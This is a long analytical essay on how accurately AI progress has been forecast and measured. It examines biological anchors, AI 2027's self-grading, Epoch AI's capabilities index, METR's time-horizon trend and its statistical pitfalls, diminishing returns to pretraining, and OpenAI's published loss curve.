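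Alexander describes the gap between the models of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a study of six image recognition models, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general abilities. Later research suggested that progress is instead slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, than at the frontier. Her adjustment made the error worse, but even the unadjusted rate of about 70% a year would have been too low.

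One commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra had settled on a date that sounded reasonable, and that she would have adjusted some other number if she had got algorithmic progress right. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose because only one usable study existed at the time. The commenter answered that she did have room, since she later shortened her timeline by changing about five other parts of the model. The exchange did not settle the matter, but the suspicion applies equally to the corrected date of 2030. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, which is no evidence that it is right, since current opinion may be wrong in the same way that opinion in 2020 was.

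### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's median forecast for AI that could outperform human programmers was 2030.

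The team has graded its own predictions twice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025; the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew on schedule compared with a corrected version of the team's forecast, but a third too slowly compared with the chart it first published, which contained an error.

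In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two grades are not quite comparable, because the second left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench. The first grade was 65%, but it would have been 75% if the team had averaged over individual predictions. The August review found larger misses in predictions about things other than the technology. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, American companies had not secured themselves against criminal groups and insiders, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had barely moved.

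Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shifted Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, the milestone would arrive in mid-2027.

Other forecasts of fast progress are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, the decline of open-source models, as clearly wrong. The other four are undecided. Anthropic has forecast AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered unlikely.

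Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents for the end of 2025 with the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the survey gives a broader picture of how accurately believers in fast progress forecast.

| Question | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
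|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
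| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the benchmark results well, but revenue was nearly double what they expected. An outdated starting figure explains some of that gap, but not most of it. Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

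### Dates for AGI

Expert panels still give much later dates for AGI than *AI 2027* does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume AGI arrives this century, which each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median date would fall in the late 2050s.

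Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 milestone covers only programming. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the panel had to allow for regulation and other delays.

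The panel's short-term forecasts already look slow. In April and May 2026, the experts predicted that the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. The experts expected models to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. If this measure doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. Underestimating progress on software tasks weakens any argument that relies on the panel's judgement of pace, though it does not show that 2050 is too late for AGI.

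### Who was wrong, and about what

Several of these errors can be compared by dividing the actual pace of events by the forecast pace. Counted in factors of ten, effective compute grew about 1.85 times as fast as the biological anchors model assumed. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra estimates that AI has been reaching the milestones she set in January at 1.3 to 1.5 times the pace she predicted. Events have moved 0.65 to 0.9 times as fast as AI 2027 predicted. Mainstream forecasters, and even some who took fast progress seriously, have therefore tended to underestimate the pace. AI 2027, the fastest well-known scenario, overestimated it, but by a smaller factor than the biological anchors model underestimated it.

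The underestimates are mostly about examinations, mathematics, cybersecurity and money. The overestimates are mostly about robots, governments, company security and public opinion, where results depend on the physical world or on people changing what they do. Cotra's milestones for 2026 show the same divide. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, but by August she knew of none that had organised a wedding and was unsure whether any had organised a child's birthday party. She had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. Programming is an exception to the divide, since forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench and too little on time horizons. Revenue is the other exception, because it depends on customers changing their habits but grew faster than almost anyone predicted.

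Surveys of AI researchers are a weak guide to when AGI will arrive because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, forecasting takes different skills from research. Skilled short-term forecasters may not be a better guide. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected them later, so success on these questions is only weak evidence of who is right about AGI.

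## Whether the measures exaggerate progress

Most of the evidence that progress sped up in 2024 comes from two charts, one of the ECI and one of METR's time horizons. Both would exaggerate progress if developers trained models for the kinds of tasks the charts cover, or if equal steps on their axes stood for smaller and smaller improvements. However, an error distorts the pace only if it changes from one model to the next. If a chart showed every model at twice its real ability, the levels would be wrong but the growth rate would be right.

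### How the ECI turns scores into a scale

Few AI models have taken the same set of tests, and most tests become too easy within a few years. Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, treats each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty as unknown numbers and looks for the values that best explain the results. Ho and colleagues put models in place of pupils and whole benchmarks in place of questions:

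score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that both slopes are 1 and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. These scores put A one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%. B is therefore two units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

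No set of values fits real data perfectly, so a program searches for the values that minimize the squared errors. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Their program used no release dates or compute figures, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time. The rate was 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the ECI's present scale.

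A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only one point more almost a year later. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 154 in November 2025. But the uncertainty range is 115 to 133 for GPT-4 and 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the slow pace before April 2024 is much less certain than the fast pace after it. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a gain of 20 points in a year.

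The formula gives each model a single capability number, which hides its strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are. If developers did more of this each year, the ECI would exaggerate the pace of progress as well as the level of capability.

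### How METR's trend has changed

METR fits a similar S-curve, but uses the time a task takes a person as the measure of its difficulty. For each AI model,

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which the odds are even. GPT-4's, for example, is about four minutes.

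The seven-month doubling time comes from Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors, who introduced the measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The most recent estimate, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is 3.6 months.

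| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These figures do not all come from the same tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it acknowledged that the change slightly altered what it was estimating. It had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite and estimated the times for the others.

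Models have also improved faster than METR can write tasks for them. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly every task, METR can set a lower limit on its time horizon but can barely set an upper one. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a width that Ajeya Cotra attributed to the benchmark being nearly saturated. At the latest doubling time, that range covers more than a year of progress.

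METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On the longer tasks, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could do work that takes a person about a working week, and the exponential trend had continued. Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 that reasoning models would improve most on tasks where a program can check the answer, said he was not surprised.

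### Errors that change the level and errors that change the pace

METR's chart relies on rough measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR typically averages about four attempts per task, counts only the successful ones, and uses an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

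The doubling time is steadier because the trend is a line on a logarithmic axis, so multiplying every time horizon by 2.3 moves the line up without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, an ordinary expert would take longer on those tasks than the recorded time. METR would then have underestimated the longest time horizons, and the real trend would be faster than the published one.

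Training aimed at tasks like those in METR's suite could instead exaggerate the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning tasks, and OpenAI had said it was training its coding models for such work. The post argues that the chart covers what developers were already working on, so the results may not apply to other work. It does not accuse them of trying to improve their position on the chart.

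In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the charts with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's trend put the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap comes from converting ECI scores into time horizons, which METR did not do, and part from test tasks being tidier than research.

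If the gap stayed at 33-fold, performance on real work would lag the tests by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. The charts would then greatly overstate the level of ability but not how fast it is growing. Naam, however, believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but evidence of this kind could show that the charts exaggerate the pace.

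### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI checked how well different curves predicted data that came after the data used to fit them, to guard against reading a bend into a chart. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, where t is time and the other letters are constants.

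| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A speed-up whose strength depends on p |
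| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed proportion |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores. It then added one more model, refitted the curve and repeated the comparison, continuing until the data ran out. The main measure of accuracy was the average error over the following six months. Having many adjustable constants gives a curve little advantage in this test, because it can fit past scores closely and still predict later ones badly.

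The reasoning split did best across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. Several of the other curves that speed up predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is good evidence that the pace rose but weak evidence about whether it is still rising. The reasoning split also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since Epoch AI chose that dividing line after reasoning models had turned out to matter. Developers started using more RL and more inference compute within the same few months, so the curve cannot separate their effects.

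The jump may explain why Epoch AI's other analysis put the bend in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, while the bend in METR's data came in October. If capabilities jump and then grow faster, two connected lines will fit the data best if they bend before the jump, because the second line has to start rising early to reach the new level.

A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained much for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a moderate change of pace. It also warns that the three measures that did show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where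 a program can check the answers. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

### A forecast of a plateau

Ge and colleagues read METR's data differently in February 2026. Written out, their two-part model of a time horizon h is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where b and r are the S-curves for base capability and reasoning, r is zero for models without reasoning, and the two constants set how much each part contributes. On their measure of error, where lower is better, this model scored 204 and METR's exponential scored 340. When they replaced the two S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875. A single S-curve did best of all, at 27.

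That comparison depends heavily on the newest models, because it squares errors measured in minutes. A 10% error is 12 minutes for a model with a two-hour time horizon and 24 seconds for one with a four-minute horizon, so after squaring, the first counts 900 times as much. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon instead, so the two errors count equally, and its exponential then explains 98% of the variation. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason and because they fitted and judged their curves on the same 15 models. The single S-curve had by far the smallest error, but its forecast was the first to fail.

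The two-part model agreed with METR's extrapolation until about July 3, 2026, and predicted a plateau after that. Both of its S-curves had passed their inflection points by early June, so each could at most double from then on, and their product could rise less than fourfold. With a seven-month doubling time, two hours in November 2025 becomes about four hours in early July, so the model's ceiling was roughly 17 hours. In its November update, METR put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, a working week, with no sign of a slowdown.

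METR's newest tasks are not the ones Ge and colleagues used, and many of their human times are estimates, so how far the forecast missed is uncertain. But for the forecast to be right, measurement error would have to affect mainly the new tasks, since an error common to all tasks would raise the starting point too. The seven-month exponential also missed badly, giving under seven hours for November 2026. Ge and colleagues were right that the old exponential was fragile, but progress turned out faster than it predicted.

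The forecast included one exception, that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would postpone the plateau. A defender could say that such a breakthrough must have happened in 2026, but unless someone can identify it without looking at the chart, the same defence could explain away any result that contradicted the forecast.

### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

A deeper objection applies to every curve on these charts, including those that predicted well. Saying that progress is faster now than in 2023 means comparing the size of two improvements, which requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, lacks this property because it only ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is much larger than the difference between topaz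 and corundum.

The ECI's intervals come from a logistic curve, which counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Nobody has shown that these gains are equal in anything except log-odds, and a differently shaped S-curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Intelligence tests have the same weakness. A 15-point IQ gap near the average equals one near the top because the test's designers defined them that way.

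Time horizons have real units, but treating hours as units of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. In hours, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. It seems more sensible to count doublings, which puts the update at about 1.3, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. But counting doublings is nearly the same as using the ECI in other units. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Pretraining loss also has fixed units, but it misses most of what RL adds, which is one reason it can fall smoothly while the ECI speeds up.

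A smooth change of scale would not remove the bend in 2024, but the bend could be partly an artifact if the scale itself changes abruptly at that point. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If they separate strong models more finely than the old ones did, the same improvement will produce a larger measured gain. The slopes in the ECI formula are meant to correct for this, but they do so properly only if every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones from a different collection. The two charts may therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. WeirdML V2, a single test not assembled from different collections, showed no speed-up, although its scarce early data and unusual rules could also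 explain that.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a distortion of this kind in METR's data. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three, so progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

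This finding does not support the claim that the recent pace is exaggerated. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between the releases of GPT-4 in early 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, so the chart overstates their improvement in that period. The doublings since then have been harder to achieve but have come faster. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

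Some claims about pace don't depend on an agreed scale. On the MATH benchmark, a model came close to the score forecast for 2025 three years early, and that remains true however the scores are scaled. Epoch AI's test is also still useful as a test of prediction, because a curve that speeds up forecast later scores better than a straight line did. But the objection does undermine using these results to support a claim about intelligence, such as "AI is improving twice as fast". It applies equally to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with its disputed estimate of a doubled pace, and to anyone who cites the flat-looking loss curve as proof of stagnation.

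### Earlier illusions of progress

Machine learning researchers have been wrong about their own progress before. *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes parts of a neural network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. The papers used such different datasets, networks and measures that the review could not determine how much the field had improved in three decades. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 then-recent neural methods for recommending products. It could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and comparatively simple methods often beat six of those.

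In both fields, researchers had chosen which rival methods to compare with their own, and had often tuned their own more carefully. The same mistake could not easily produce the trends in the ECI or in time horizons. METR runs the models on shared tasks, Epoch AI runs many of its own tests, and the differences between a 2023 model and a 2026 model are far larger than the margins in the audits. The audits are more relevant to claims about individual new methods. They also show that researchers can report steady improvements for years before anyone checks whether those improvements amount to real progress.

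### Two checks outside the benchmarks

Open problems in mathematics can serve as a test of AI, although nobody designed them for that purpose. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

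Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This counts against the objection that AI merely searches for counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found. The count of solved problems is therefore strong evidence that the gains in mathematics are real. It is less useful for measuring the pace of progress, because steady improvement can produce a sudden wave of solutions if many problems need about the same level of ability. The count also depends on how much compute companies chose to devote to famous problems that year.

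Models did much less well when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

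Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but when Epoch AI staff graded the models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. A gap that large suggests that the ECI misses much of what matters in this kind of work. Unlike checking whether a proof is correct, choosing which result deserves a reader's attention takes judgement, which the models METR tested also struggled with. However, the grades reflect the demanding standards of one employer doing a particular kind of research, and a single round of grading cannot show how quickly models are approaching those standards.

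## Returns to more pretraining

The best evidence at the time that more pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains came from two models, one from OpenAI and one from xAI. OpenAI's Orion, the model behind many of the November 2024 reports of a plateau, was released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI relied on a larger pretraining run and left out the RL on reasoning that produced o1. By the estimates Toby Ord cites, GPT-4.5 took about ten times GPT-4's training compute. He wrote that OpenAI was disappointed with it and soon retired it, and that xAI used even more compute on a model he ranked only about fifth.

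Ord's own conclusion was more careful, because "scaling has stalled" can mean several things. The scaling law might have failed, so that a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the formula predicts. Developers might have stopped increasing compute as quickly. Or each tenfold increase might lower the loss as predicted but be less useful in practice. Ord thinks the law may well have held exactly. But he estimates that yearly growth in training compute fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that OpenAI's leading model had only about twice GPT-4's compute almost three years later. Epoch AI's average of fivefold growth a year since 2020 includes the faster early years. Ord also thinks each tenfold increase now has less practical value, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had to make do with material like Reddit comments.

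Ord judged that pretraining was contributing about half as much to progress as it had before GPT-4, and he left open whether the decline would last. His estimate counts only the gains from adding more chips. He credits researchers with the gains from finding more efficient ways to pretrain a model of the same size.

One commenter who disagreed with him repeated Gwern's point that a tenfold step was bound to look modest after the hundredfold step to GPT-4. The commenter added that developers would not have the hardware for another hundredfold step until sometime between 2028 and 2030.

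### A rich developer and a poor one

The theoretical case for shrinking gains compares two developers who differ only in money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that both train on the same kind of text and that loss follows a power law with a floor:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The poor developer keeps its budget flat, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year from these gains alone. The rich developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The part of the loss above the floor then changes as follows.

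| Year | Rich developer's budget | Poor developer's reducible loss | Rich developer's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the rich developer keeps increasing its spending. Between years 10 and 15, the rich developer's budget grows almost 600-fold and its loss falls by 0.012. The poor developer's loss falls more than five times as much over the same years because it still has further to fall. The timing of the peak is uncertain. With an exponent of 0.057, close to the 2020 estimates, the gap would peak after about ten years.

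The gap closes this quickly only if both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a later paper from the same MIT group, gives reason to doubt that they do. It found that most of the gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs, so a developer who can afford only small runs would get little of the 2.8-fold yearly improvement and would catch up much more slowly.

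It is also unclear how small a gap in loss has to be before it stops mattering. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, or 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 80 in year 15. They take this increase as a sign that the models are converging. But 80 tokens is only a short paragraph, so the observer could still tell the models apart quite easily.

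Small differences also compound over long tasks. If a model must get all p steps of a task right, its success rate is the single-step rate raised to the power p, and the paper finds that the rich developer's advantage lasts longer as p grows. The evidence from real models is mixed. Commercial models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had moved closer to the best model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. In the paper's comparison by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen.

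Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to RL or to training on model-generated text. Both change what a model learns, so the fixed floor for predicting human text may not limit them.

### A benchmark with a ceiling

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted MMLU-Pro scores against training compute and concluded more broadly that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI". On the fitted curve, a model trained with 10^25 operations gains about 12 percentage points from the next tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 the gain is about 3 points, and beyond 10^27 it is less than 1 point.

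The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It is an S-curve anchored to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, so Shukla had to assume its shape. He took an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues and applied it to compute, but in their formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is about half as large and falls outside Shukla's uncertainty band. An exponent that is too large makes the remaining loss shrink too quickly, so the curve flattens too early.

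Shukla also treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. His curve reaches 90% at the amount of compute he gives for Claude 4.1, which would mean AGI had arrived by 2025. Since he argues that AGI is still a long way off, the score can't be a good measure of it.

Test scores are capped at 100%, so the points gained per tenfold increase in compute must eventually shrink, even with a better exponent. A model that scores 90% can gain at most ten more points. But the last few points can represent large improvements. Suppose one model gets 99% of single steps right and another gets 99.9%. They differ by less than one point on a test of single steps, but on a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%.

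A test with a maximum score can provide evidence of diminishing returns if progress is measured in errors instead of points. On Shukla's curve, going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute and halves the errors. If each further 5.6-fold increase also halved the errors, returns would be steady in that sense, even though the gains in points would shrink from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25. This doesn't happen on the curve only because it levels off near 95%. That limit might be real, for instance if some of the test's official answers are wrong, but it would then be a limit of the test.

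Harder tests still show improvement after models have reached the top score on an easier one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. But that score and the ECI both reflect RL and long reasoning as well as pretraining, so researchers have to look at the loss to find out what pretraining alone has achieved.

### OpenAI's loss curve

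Leading companies had long kept their pretraining losses secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that the loss is the best guide to progress in AI and proposed that companies use it in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors.

The data covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

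Most of the reduction in loss since GPT-4 came after GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, despite being released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 had reached a lower loss, 0.876, but OpenAI did not build on it. The loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

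The seven-fold figure compares 2026 with a period of uneven progress. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 in at most 15 months, or at least 0.064 a year. Excluding GPT-4.5, it then fell by less than 0.01 over the next two years. The pace in 2026 was therefore far more than seven times the pace during that plateau, but no more than about two and a half times the pace before it. The same 13 points can fairly be described as showing either a sevenfold speedup in pretraining or a recovery from a long stall.

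Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, correctly took the figures as confirmation that pretraining still works. Their horizontal axis is the date, so they don't show how much compute the improvements took. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on that axis. Without it, it is hard to tell even whether GPT-4.5 was a failure. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower. If GPT-4 used a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3.5, each earlier tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.04, and GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend. If GPT-4 used only ten times as much as GPT-3.5, that tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.08, and the return has since more than halved. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute used for either model.

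Recent models may not have needed record amounts of compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinchilla, in 2022, took only about 170 times less than 10^26. If OpenAI's recent models are similar, much of the fall in loss came from better methods and data, and by Ord's definition it would be little evidence of the returns to adding chips.

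### Why the loss fell in 2026

One possible cause is that AI now speeds up AI research. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's faster progress to help from AI, and this effect could keep growing. But this explanation doesn't fit the timing of OpenAI's break well. A major pretraining run takes three or four months by outside estimates, so if a model was released in February or March 2026, researchers must have settled its design in 2025, when AI could do much less of their work.

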